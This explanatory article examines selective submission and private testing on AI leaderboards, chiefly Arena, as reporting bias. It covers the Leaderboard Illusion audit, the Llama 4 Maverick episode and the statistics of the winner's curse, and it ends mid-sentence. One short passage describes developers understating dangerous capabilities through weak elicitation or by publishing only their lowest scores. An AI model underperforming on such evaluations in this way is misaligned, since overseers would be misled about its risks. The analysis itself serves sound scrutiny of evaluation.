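# Selective Submission and Private Testing on AI Leaderboards as Reporting Bias

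## How model rankings work and what reporting bias is

Reporting bias is the distortion of the public record that occurs when people decide whether to publish a result based on what it shows. The best-known cases are in medicine. If a drug company runs several trials and publishes only the favourable ones, even a doctor who reads every published paper will think the drug is better than it is. The same bias can affect leaderboards, the public rankings of AI models, because a developer (the company or group that builds a model) can test many versions before release and publish only the best score.

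Much of the discussion concerns Arena, a leaderboard website where anyone can compare chatbots for free. The research organisation LMSYS launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, called it the de facto standard for comparing generative AI models.

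### From votes to a score

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets two answers side by side, from "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that one answer is better, that the two are tied, or that both are bad. The platform picks the two models, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes, and reveals their names only after the vote. Votes from people who already know the names do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

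On a fixed benchmark, by contrast, every model answers the same questions, and the score is usually the share it gets right. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, is a common example. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out Arena's method, grants that such tests are cheap and repeatable, but objects that the questions can leak into training data over time and that many of the things people ask a chatbot have no single right answer. On Arena, each model gets different prompts, voters and opponents, so a plain win rate could overstate the ability of a model that happened to draw weak opponents.

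The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, deals with this. It gives each AI model a strength, θ, and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

The difference θ_A − θ_B is the log-odds of a win for A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability of winning to its probability of losing. If the two strengths are equal, A's probability of winning is one half. Arena's software estimates all the models' strengths together by looking for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Clayton's *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* shows that this is ordinary logistic regression, in which each vote is a row of data with +1 for one model, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. A tie counts as half a win and half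 a loss. The method can also rank two models that were never compared directly, using their results against shared opponents.

Arena began with the Elo system from chess, which gives recent games more weight because players improve or decline. A fixed version of an AI model does neither, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post on the change of method, gives this as a reason for moving to Bradley-Terry. The chess-like numbers stayed. To get an Arena score, the operator stretches and shifts the strengths:

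$$\text{Arena score} = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\theta$$

The factor 400/ln 10 is about 174, so one unit of log-odds equals about 174 points. The 1000 is arbitrary because the formula for the probability of a win uses only differences between ratings. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which describes a separate ranking on the same scale, gives the conversion and notes that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

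Gaps between leading models are far smaller than that. In 2026 Arena listed Claude Fable 5, at its "high" setting, at 1506 and GLM-5.3 Flash at 1475. Dividing the 31-point gap by 174 gives log-odds of 0.18, which is a win rate of 54% for the higher model, counting ties as half wins. The gap was larger in *DSArena* (2026), a ranking of data-science agents, where Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 points. That is odds of about 2.15 to one, or a win rate of 68%.

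### What the interval around a score covers

A score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and Arena prints a 95% confidence interval beside it. If Arena repeated the voting many times with new visitors and prompts, about 95 in 100 intervals computed this way would contain the model's true score. In a late-2026 snapshot of the leaderboard, one Google model ranked first at 1526 ± 10, from 4,273 votes, and another ranked second at 1522 ± 5, from 20,779 votes.

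The width depends mostly on the number of votes. For evenly matched models, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly 2/√n after n votes. Multiplying by 174 points, and by 1.96 for 95% confidence, gives a half-width of about 681/√n points. That comes to 10.4 for the first model and 4.7 for the second, close to the printed figures. At very high vote counts the printed intervals are wider than this, partly because Arena gives extra weight to rare pairings, which adds variance, as its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains. The printed figures also indicate that Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and divides by ln 10, although one of its own explanations leaves out the division. Without it, the second model's interval would be about ± 11.

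With 1,000 votes, the interval's half-width is about 22 points, which is more than the gap between 20th place (1487) and 53rd place (1467) in the same snapshot. Arena therefore also prints a range of ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above its lower end. By this rule, the leader, at 1526, could rank anywhere from first to third.

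A 95% confidence interval on a leaderboard score accounts only for chance variation in the votes. The 95% holds if the score would have been published whatever it turned out to be. If someone saw several scores first and chose which to publish, the interval does not account for that choice.

### Private testing and the winner's curse

For a model that is already public, Arena's rules come close to meeting that condition. According to its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, nobody can halt testing once it begins, and the score is published at the end. Arena also offers private testing for unreleased models. It enters the model under an anonymous label, collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws it first, gives the result privately to the developer and removes the model from the site. A developer may test several variants, meaning versions that it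 could release under the same name, but only a variant that is later released publicly gets a place on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues counted 27 Meta variants on the site in the run-up to the Llama 4 release.

Versions of a model released under the same name can differ substantially. When LMSYS first separated the votes for two 2023 versions of GPT-4, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, although changes in who was voting may explain part of the gap. A developer with several candidates at the end of training therefore has good reason to test which one people prefer. This testing becomes a problem when the developer lets only the best result become public, which is called selective submission.

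Suppose someone tosses five fair coins ten times each and publishes only the highest count of heads. Any one coin will show five heads on average, but the best of the five will show 6.8 on average, and about 61% of the time it will show seven or more. The published count is accurate but a poor guide to that coin's next ten tosses, which will average five heads. A score picked for being the highest tends to exceed the true value, which statisticians call the winner's curse. New tosses don't have this bias because they played no part in the choice. On Arena, the equivalent of new tosses is votes cast after the developer has chosen its variant. If Arena first tested a model anonymously, it marks the model's score as "preliminary" until enough votes have arrived after the public release.

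In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Arena without disclosing that they were the same. Most of the team works at Cohere, which developed the model and has other models on Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Each score had an interval of roughly ±21 points, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. Nothing had gone wrong with the voting, but a developer free to publish only the higher score would have ranked four places higher with the same model.

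Real variants differ in quality as well as in luck, so a developer who picks the highest score benefits from both. Only the gain from quality will last when new votes come in. Luck's share of the gain grows with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of votes for each. Singh and colleagues object that this selection violates the Bradley-Terry model's assumption of unbiased sampling, because the best of several estimates is on average higher than a single estimate, but the published ranking treats the two the same way.

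### Terms from clinical trials

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades and have separate names for its forms. Publication bias affects whole studies. If a company runs ten trials of a drug and publishes only the four that went well, the other six are missing from the record. Selective outcome reporting happens within a single study, as when researchers measure blood pressure, heart attacks and deaths but report only blood pressure because nothing else improved. Under-reporting of harms occurs when an article describes a treatment's benefits in full but omits the side effects or mentions them too vaguely for anyone to count.

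Selective submission on Arena most closely resembles publication bias, because the entire test of a rejected variant stays private. The other two kinds of reporting bias also have counterparts. A developer might announce its model's rank in coding, where the model leads, and omit its overall rank. A developer might also describe a new model's abilities over several pages and its safety failures in one sentence.

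Two of the remedies also come from medicine. Preregistration means recording the plan of a test, with a time stamp that others can check, before anyone knows the results. Readers can then compare the report with the plan and see whether the main outcome changed. A registry is a lasting list of planned tests, such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States, which readers can use to find trials that were registered but never published. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two medical standards for what to write down: SPIRIT, which lists what a trial's plan should contain, and CONSORT, a checklist for the report afterwards. A checklist improves the reports that are written but doesn't ensure that every trial is reported.

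The regulator's file is the collection of trial results that a company submits to the authority that approves drugs. It often contains more results than the journals do.

| Clinical trials | Arena | Role in both |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of a drug | Test of a variant | Yields a result that depends partly on chance |
| Drug company | Developer | Gains from a good result |
| Journal | Public leaderboard | Shows readers the published results |
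| Regulator's file | Operator's private log | Holds results that the public has not seen |

The comparison is loose in places, and the first row is the weakest. Ten trials of one drug all measure the same thing, so hiding six of them hides evidence about the product patients will take, whereas ten model variants are ten different products. A poor score for a discarded variant therefore reveals little about the released one. To judge how much luck the published score contains, an outsider mainly needs to know how many hidden tests there were and how widely their scores varied. A hidden result bears directly on the released model only when the variants are nearly the same, as with the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B.

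The comparison in the last row is also imperfect, because a drug regulator can demand data by law and refuse to approve a drug, while Arena has its log only because the votes pass through its own site. Arena also states that it sells evaluation services to the developers it ranks. The log is still useful, because a developer can run a fixed benchmark on its own computers as often as it likes, possibly without any outsider having a record of the attempts.

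### When the convenient result is a low one

Developers want high scores on leaderboards, but they have an incentive to score low on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon. A high score on these evaluations may lead to costly safeguards or a delayed release. In some of them, the model answers questions or performs tasks. Others are experiments that compare people working with the model's help to people working without it. Developers publish the results in a model report, often called a system card.

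A low score is therefore convenient for the developer, and one that ran several tests and published only the lowest score would understate the danger. A developer could also get a low score without hiding any tests, by putting little effort into elicitation, the use of prompts, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts to bring out a model's best performance. A complete list of tests would not reveal this, so readers would also need to know how hard the testers tried.

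## Finding out what was tested privately: the Chatbot Arena audit

If a developer publishes only its best result, the leaderboard does not show how many other variants the developer tested. Arena's operators recorded that number privately, and in early 2025 they did not release it. But ordinary visitors chat with the variants in private testing and can ask them who made them. Singh and colleagues used this to count hidden tests for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, released in April 2025 and published later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

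### How the team found hidden variants

Most of the audit's data came from Arena itself. The largest source held about 2 million battles, Arena's term for comparisons between two anonymous models. Leaderboard snapshots from January 2024 to April 2025 covered 243 public models from 42 developers. Neither source could reveal private tests, because the operators had apparently removed unreleased models from both before sharing them.

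The team therefore collected its own sample, using a script that started about 150 battles a day on Arena from January to March 2025, 5,864 in all. The script asked both models who they were, and in some battles also who had trained them. It then asked an easy question, such as the capital of England, so that both answers would be right, and voted for a tie. It recorded each model's label along with its answers. A label that matched no public model, such as "kronus", meant that the model was being tested privately, and its answers suggested who had developed it. Kronus's answers identified it as a Meta model 73 times. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should have had little effect on the ranking.

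Between 9 and 28 March, the team also collected about 500 battles from Arena's vision ranking, where users ask questions about images. The table shows how many private variants the team found, excluding a few experimental models that belonged to Arena's own operators.

| Developer | Main ranking | Vision ranking only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 | 43 |
| Google | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 | 7 |
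| Cohere | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Alibaba, Reka, StepFun and xAI | 1 each | 0 | 1 each |
| Unknown | 14 | 0 | 14 |

The team found no private variant from an academic laboratory.

### What the counts leave out

The audit counted labels, and two labels can belong to the same model. When the team entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B for its own experiment, an outsider using this method would have counted two variants. Meta's 27 labels may therefore represent fewer than 27 distinct models.

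Asking a model who made it can also give the wrong answer. Some of the operators' own experimental models named OpenAI or Google as their maker. One of Nvidia's variants answered that it was built on Llama, a Meta model family whose weights anyone can download. If a university fine-tuned Llama and entered the result, the model might still name Meta, and the audit would count it as Meta's instead of the university's. The 14 unidentified variants could have come from any provider.

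These errors are unlikely to change the overall result for Meta. For 20 of its 27 variants, the attribution is based on at least eight answers each. The other seven, labelled unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, gave only 18 answers between them. Even without those seven, Meta would have twice as many variants as Google.

The script could also have missed variants that were on the site only briefly. If a variant appeared in 1% of battles, a sample of 150 battles a day had a 22% chance of missing it on a given day (0.99 to the power of 150) and about a 1 in 40,000 chance of missing it for a whole week. The vision sample was much smaller, at about 25 battles a day, and had a 17% chance of missing such a variant for a week.

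Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species from a limited number of sightings. Their Chao1 formula estimates the minimum number of unseen species as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. Two of Meta's 27 variants identified themselves once and two did so twice, which suggests that the script missed about one more.

The counts also depend on the period sampled. The sample covers the weeks before Meta released Llama 4, when the company had the most reason to test. A developer with no launch that spring would appear to test less than it usually did. According to one caption in the paper, Meta tested all 27 variants in March alone, but the paper's records list two of them, frost and anonymous-engine-2, on the site in February.

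The most important gap in the audit is the missing private scores. Without them, the team could not tell how widely Meta's variants differed or whether Meta released the one that scored highest. The audit shows that Meta had the opportunity to submit selectively on a large scale. The team had to use simulations and its own test submissions to estimate how much a developer could gain from doing so.

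The paper acknowledges that Cohere, where eight of the 13 authors worked, has its own models on the ranking. According to the paper, the study began when Cohere's researchers noticed that Arena was showing their model Aya Expanse less often than proprietary models. They wrote to the operators in November 2024 and learned from the exchange that some developers were testing several variants privately.

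That history is a good reason to check the paper's interpretations, but it matters less for the counts. The paper lists the labels it attributed to each developer, with sample answers. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes six claims, but not the figure of 27. LMArena also confirmed that it had "helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4", according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

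### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025. Its announcement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison in *Llama 4*, advertised one of the models, Maverick, with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that this version reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Meta had tuned the ranked version of Maverick for conversation, and it was not the version people could download. Its full label, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was a hint of this, but heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Meta had not told readers that the score did not apply to the freely available model. When asked, Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and had optimised this one for chat.

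In a statement on 8 April, quoted by Willison (2025), the operators wrote that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. They also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) described the answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The operators then added the downloadable version to Arena, where it performed significantly worse, according to The Decoder.

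Chance variation in the votes probably explains little of the drop, because voters were judging two different models. Collecting more votes on the experimental version would not have exposed the problem, since people may well have kept preferring its style. Readers needed to know that the ranked model was not the one they could download.

Arena's rules did not specifically prohibit testing customised versions, as heise online noted, but the policy LMSYS (2024) published limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use through open weights, a public API (a connection for other software) or a public service. Under that policy, Meta could test its experimental version privately but had to make it available before it could be ranked publicly. The operators control the leaderboard, so they were partly responsible for the lapse.

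In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Singh and colleagues write that a developer tested 27 private variants before making one model public in second place. This wording is imprecise, because the published score belonged to a different model from the one people could download. The audit also doesn't establish which of the 27 labels, if any, belonged to the experimental Maverick.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* (January 2026). Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him at greater length, saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This fits the Maverick case, but the remarks are about benchmarks in general and do not explain how Meta chose among its private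 variants. LeCun was also leaving to found a start-up and was critical of Meta's AI operation.

### Whether private testing was disclosed and open to all

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred developers. LMArena replied that the policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release.

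The 2024 policy supports the operators in that it disclosed the existence of private testing. The LMSYS post, dated 1 March 2024 and last updated on 31 May, sets out the procedure for private testing, including the developer's option to withdraw a model. Willison (2024) quoted the passage on anonymous testing on 30 April 2024, so that passage was public a year before the audit appeared.

The same text does not mention testing many variants of one model in parallel. It refers to "unreleased models" but sets no limit on their number and does not warn that a published score may be the best of several. A careful reader in 2024 could have known that private tests took place, but not that a single developer might run 27 of them before a launch. In its reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, and the mid-2025 revision of its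 *Chatbot Arena Policy* includes that statement.

The operators also seem not to have followed their own policy on sharing data. In the 2024 policy, they promised to share 20% of the votes periodically, including votes on models that had never been on the leaderboard, with those models labelled "anonymous". Singh and colleagues found that the released datasets contained no private battles. In the 2025 revision, the operators say only that they "may" release such data. Even full compliance would not have revealed how many variants each developer had tested, because every private model would have had the same label.

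In an earlier reply, the operators argued that their policy prevented developers from reporting only their highest score, because Arena published a score only for the model a developer released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this reply disappointing because it did not address the main objection. A developer can follow the rule and still benefit from selection by releasing whichever variant scored highest. The rule should stop a developer from advertising one variant's score while releasing another, although it failed to do so with Maverick.

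The 2024 text again gives the operators some support on whether private testing was open to everyone, since it offers testing to "open-source and commercial model providers" and excludes nobody. However, it doesn't explain how to apply or how limited capacity would be shared, and its FAQ calls decisions about which models to add "rather ad-hoc". LMArena says that developers may submit as many variants as they like while there is capacity, and that larger companies submit more because they build more. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators said they were trying to satisfy all requests "within our capacity".

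Singh and colleagues infer from the absence of academic laboratories among the private testers that the operators told only certain developers they could test multiple variants. That is possible, but the laboratories may have had nothing to test, or may have known about the option and not asked. A record of requests and refusals would settle which explanation is right, but the operators did not publish one with their reply.

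LMArena counted nine private tests by Cohere from January 2025 onwards, including tests of vision models, and said this was two to three times the number for companies such as xAI and OpenAI. The 2024 text has no bearing on these tests, but the audit's own figures do. Singh and colleagues found six and state that Cohere had run none before this period. LMArena's count weakens the claim of favouritism, because it shows that a smaller company could get several tests if it knew to ask. It does not show that other small developers knew, and Cohere had found out only through its correspondence with the operators.

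The two figures for Cohere are also a rare check on the scraping method. If all nine tests took place by the end of March, the script missed a third of them. But some may have taken place later, because LMArena's count continued into the spring.

### Access to users' prompts

Private testing also gives developers data, because each battle sends a real user's prompt to the developer's model. A developer that serves its model through its own API can collect all of these prompts, while one whose model runs elsewhere must often rely on public data or request 20% of the data involving its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. To test whether training on such data helps, they fine-tuned a small Cohere model three times, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena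 battles. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%, while scores on MMLU fell slightly. LMArena objects that the result does not apply to Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a static test with no human votes. The team chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for models trained on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that such training helps with similar prompts, but it does not show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard, or that Google or OpenAI trained on the prompts they received.

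## Calculating how much choosing the best variant raises a score

The advantage from private testing was the most disputed number in the audit. Singh and colleagues wrote that testing ten variants could raise a developer's best score by about 100 points, while LMArena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests. The estimates differ so much because the two sides were measuring different things. Private testing can raise a score through luck in the votes or by finding a better model, and each effect needs its own calculation.

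### If all the variants are equally good

If the variants are equally good, any gain from choosing among them is luck. How much luck depends on how far a single score tends to stray from the truth. Suppose a variant meets opponents of its own strength and every vote names a winner. After n votes, its win rate will typically miss the true 50% by about 0.5/√n. Near 50%, a small change in win rate produces a change four times as large in log-odds, so the typical error in log-odds is 2/√n. At 174 points per unit of log-odds, the standard error is

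$$\sigma_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ points}$$

That is 6.3 points at 3,000 votes and 11.0 at 1,000.

Real votes depart from both assumptions, with opposite effects on the standard error. When a variant wins 75% of its battles, each vote gives less information about its rating, and the standard error at 3,000 votes rises to 7.3 points. Ties reduce the error because each counts as half a win, so results vary less than they would with only wins and losses. If a fifth of the votes are ties and the variant wins as often as it loses, the standard error falls to 5.7 points.

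The next step is to find how lucky the luckiest of N variants will be. Measured in standard errors, each variant's luck is a draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that one draw falls below x is Φ(x). If the draws are independent, the chance that all N fall below x is Φ(x) multiplied by itself N times. That gives the full distribution of the highest draw, and its average is

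$$m_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, d\!\left[\Phi(x)^N\right]$$

In *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical treatment of selection procedures, Arbuzov (2026) uses the same quantity for auctions. If several bidders estimate the value of one item and the highest estimate wins, the winner overestimates by σ × m_N on average. For equal variants on Arena, the formula gives the following average inflation.

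| Variants tested | m_N | Luck at 3,000 votes each | Luck at 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 points | 6.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 points | 16.9 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 points | 22.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 points | 24.7 points |

Extra variants add less and less. The first ten bring 9.8 points at 3,000 votes, and the next forty only 4.5 more.

Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points for 50 equal variants at 3,000 votes. Their figure is higher than 14.3 because they replace m_N with √(2 ln N), a common approximation that is always too large and is about twice the true value for two variants. The operators simulated identical submissions for the same case, starting from real Arena data, and got 11 points. The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone therefore differ by only about 7 points.

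Whether a gain of 11 to 14 points is "minimal", as LMArena called it, depends on how close the top models' scores are. In the late-2026 snapshot of the leaderboard, four points separated first place from second. The gain also depends on the number of votes. At 1,000 votes, the minimum that Arena now collects in a private test, the operators' figure of 11 points would rise to about 19.

Choosing the highest score also makes its confidence interval unreliable. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the best score, the reported 95% interval will contain the true score only about half the time (0.975 to the power of 27). With 50 variants, it will contain the true score about 28% of the time.

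### Errors that the variants share

These figures treat the variants' errors as independent. In practice, some errors affect all of them at once. If Arena's ratings for a group of opponents are five points too high, every variant that meets only those opponents will score about five points too high as well. Arbuzov notes that a bias which raises every model's score by the same amount cannot change which one wins. Choosing the highest score therefore exploits only the part of the error that differs between variants. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the luck for equal variants becomes

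$$\text{luck} = \sigma_{\text{noise}} \sqrt{1-\rho} \; m_N$$

A correlation of 0.4 would reduce the 14.3 points for 50 variants to 11.1, so shared errors, ties or both could account for the operators' slightly lower figure. The shared part of the error stays in the published score, but it is equally likely to raise or lower the score and doesn't grow as more variants are tested.

Correlation matters more on fixed benchmarks, where every model answers the same questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the winner's curse on 14 such benchmarks with a method that allows for any correlation between models. The leading score was too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and the two largest overestimates came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

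One of the 14 was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks on which the leaders scored 79.2%, with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The method could not clearly separate the top 13 models. If those 13 were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about 3.0 points too high. Xu and colleagues estimate 0.9 points. Luck separates models less when they pass and fail the same tasks, and some of the leaders are probably better than others. Even the lower estimate exceeds the median improvement in the top score during 2025, which was 0.8 points.

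These estimates cover only luck among the models on the public list. If a developer also discarded variants in private, the score was selected from more models than the list includes. Xu and colleagues identify selective reporting as a bias that their adjustment does not account for.

### If the variants differ in quality

A developer's candidates will seldom be equally good. They may have different training data, or different settings in the last stages of training. Suppose their true Arena scores have a standard deviation of σ_true. The scores that the developer sees vary for both reasons, quality and luck, and the variances add. On average, the highest observed score exceeds the variants' true average by

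$$\text{observed gain} = m_N \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

Part of this gain is real. The real share equals the share of the variance that comes from quality, which Arbuzov calls the reliability, λ:

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

Suppose a lab tests 27 variants with a true spread of 15 points and 3,000 votes each. The variance is 225 for quality and 40 for noise, which gives a total of 265 and a standard deviation of 16.3. Multiplying 16.3 by m_N gives an observed gain of about 32.5 points. Quality accounts for 85% of the variance, so 27.6 points of the gain are real and 4.9 are luck.

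Luck adds much less here than the 12.7 points it adds when all 27 variants are equal and the luckiest always gets the highest score. When the variants differ in quality, the highest score usually goes to one of the best, whose luck may have been ordinary. The table shows how much luck and real differences in quality each contribute for 27 variants at other spreads.

| True spread of the variants | Real gain, 3,000 votes | Luck, 3,000 votes | Real gain, 1,000 votes | Luck, 1,000 votes |
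|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 12.7 | 0 | 22.0 |
| 10 points | 16.9 | 6.8 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| 15 points | 27.6 | 4.9 | 24.2 | 13.0 |
| 30 points | 58.7 | 2.6 | 56.3 | 7.5 |

With fewer votes, luck adds more to the chosen variant's score, and the real gain is smaller because the developer is more likely to pick the wrong variant. A developer that wants a good model therefore has its own reason to collect more votes before choosing.

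### The estimates of 100, 50 and 11 points

The 100 points came from a simulation. Singh and colleagues drew true scores for between 1 and 50 variants from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200, took the highest, and averaged it over 100 runs for each number of variants. In the May 2025 version of the paper, the main text gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants, but an appendix describes the same graph as showing a gain of 50 points for 20 variants.

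The two descriptions cannot both be right. Dividing each gain by m_N gives the true spread it requires, which is about 65 points for a 100-point gain from 10 variants and about 27 points for a 50-point gain from 20. The abstract of the NeurIPS version by Singh and colleagues contains no figure in points.

The operators replied in a short note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. They objected that the result depended entirely on the spread the critics had chosen, and that the simulation mixed real differences between models with chance error in their scores. They argued that real differences were not a problem, because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job", and that chance error would disappear as new votes came in.

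This objection is largely correct, and the simulation has even less to do with the winner's curse than the operators suggested. The critics describe a simulation that draws true scores without simulating any votes, so the whole gain is a real difference in quality. The paper separately proves that the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. That proof is sound, but the graph does not measure this effect.

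In their appendix, Singh and colleagues add vote noise but still count the entire gain as bias. For 50 variants with a true spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes each, they report a gain of about 56 points and stress that most of it would remain however many votes came in. With the exact m_N, the gain is 47 points, of which 43 are real and 4 are luck. The 43 points would remain because Arena's voters really do prefer the chosen variant by that much.

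The operators' 11-point figure covers only the gain from luck. A developer's total gain from private testing can be larger. If the variants differ by as much as in the critics' example, testing 50 of them raises the score by about four times as much, and nearly all of that gain is permanent.

### Two tests with real models

Very little public data shows how much real variants differ. Singh and colleagues ran two small experiments on Arena in March 2025. In one, they tested two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069. The scores' intervals of roughly ±21 points imply a standard error of 10.7, so a developer that always published the higher of two such scores would overstate its model's score by 6 points on average.

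LMArena replied that the critics had left out the intervals, which it gave as 1069 ± 27 for one copy and, for the other, 1054 with a margin of 18 points on one side and 22 on the other. It said that because the intervals overlap, the scores are no evidence of a difference in performance. That is true, and the copies were in fact identical. But overlapping intervals don't rule out bias from selection. With intervals of ±21, two identical copies will have overlapping intervals more than 99% of the time, and the higher score will still be too high on average.

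In the other experiment, the team entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been strong candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them.

If these scores also had intervals of ±21 points, the intervals would run from 1076 to 1118 and from 1038 to 1080, so they would overlap. The 38-point difference between the scores would still be statistically significant. Independent errors partly cancel, so the margin for the difference is 21 × √2, or about 30 points, instead of 42. Readers who treat any overlap as a tie will miss some real differences.

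Taken at face value, the 38-point gap suggests a true spread of about 25 points between candidates, close to the 27 needed for the critics' 50-point figure. But a single pair is weak evidence. Even if the true spread were only 5 points, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time. Singh and colleagues also describe the two scores as "the extreme ends of the scores obtained by the two models". If the scores changed during the test and the team reported the widest gap, the gap was itself selected for being large. The unpublished scores of Meta's 27 variants would be much better evidence.

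### What remains unfair when the gain is real

Suppose developer A's variants have an average true score of 1200 and developer B's average 1215, both with a spread of 15 points. A tests 27 variants at 3,000 votes each and releases the winner. B submits one model without testing others. On average, A's model will have a true score of about 1228 and B's will have 1215, so Arena will usually be right to rank A's model higher. If B had also tested 27 variants and released the winner, its model's true score would have averaged about 1243. Singh and colleagues simulated a similar contest in which a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could choose among variants.

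The ranking still helps someone choose between the two released models, but it is a misleading measure of which company builds better models, because part of A's lead comes from testing several variants and choosing the best. This would matter less if every developer knew it could do the same and had equal capacity to do so. The critics and operators disagreed about this, among other things.

Testing many variants can also make rivals' scores less precise. Testing 27 variants at 3,000 votes each fills 81,000 places in battles. Arena showed new models to visitors more often than old ones, and Singh and colleagues point out that private variants counted as new, so heavy private testing could leave fewer votes for public models.

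A real gain on Arena reflects the preferences of Arena's voters and may not carry over to other uses. In the example with 27 variants, the winner's true score is about 1.8 standard deviations above the average variant. If quality at some other task has a correlation of 0.3 with the Arena score, the expected gain at that task is only about 0.55 standard deviations. If the correlation is zero, the expected gain is zero, and if it is negative, the chosen model is expected to be worse than the average variant at that task.

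Arena's prompts differ from those in many commercial uses. At the time of the audit, the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents. Singh and colleagues cite an analysis of one released sample of 33,000 conversations, in which dozens of questions concerned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. They also found that training on Arena data improved results on ArenaHard but not on MMLU, which suggests that gains on Arena-style prompts can be narrow. This experiment is only indirect evidence about selection, because it tested the effect of training rather than of choosing among finished variants.

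Developers usually weigh many tests when choosing a final model, but Singh and colleagues argue that a clear lead on Arena can tip the decision. The two Aya-Vision-32B candidates had different strengths on other benchmarks, so a developer that chose between them by Arena score alone would have given up whatever the lower-scoring one did better.

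## Testing published scores for signs of selection

The size of the winner's curse depends on how many variants a developer tested and how much they differed, and outsiders rarely know either. Medical researchers face the same problem with unpublished trials, and since the 1980s they have developed tests for signs of selection in published results. Most of these tests work badly on a model ranking. Comparing a model's votes from before and after its release would work better, but Arena keeps most of the necessary data private.

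### Funnel plots and Egger's regression

A funnel plot, which Light and Pillemer described in *Summing Up* (1984), is a scatter plot of many studies of the same treatment. Each dot shows one study's estimated effect and its precision. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster near the true effect, so the dots form a funnel. If researchers leave small studies with disappointing results unpublished, one side of the funnel's wide end will be missing.

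Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues turned this visual check into a regression in *Bias in Meta-Analysis Detected by a Simple, Graphical Test* (1997). A later simulation study, *Evaluating methods for testing publication bias in meta-analyses with confounding covariates*, gives one form of it:

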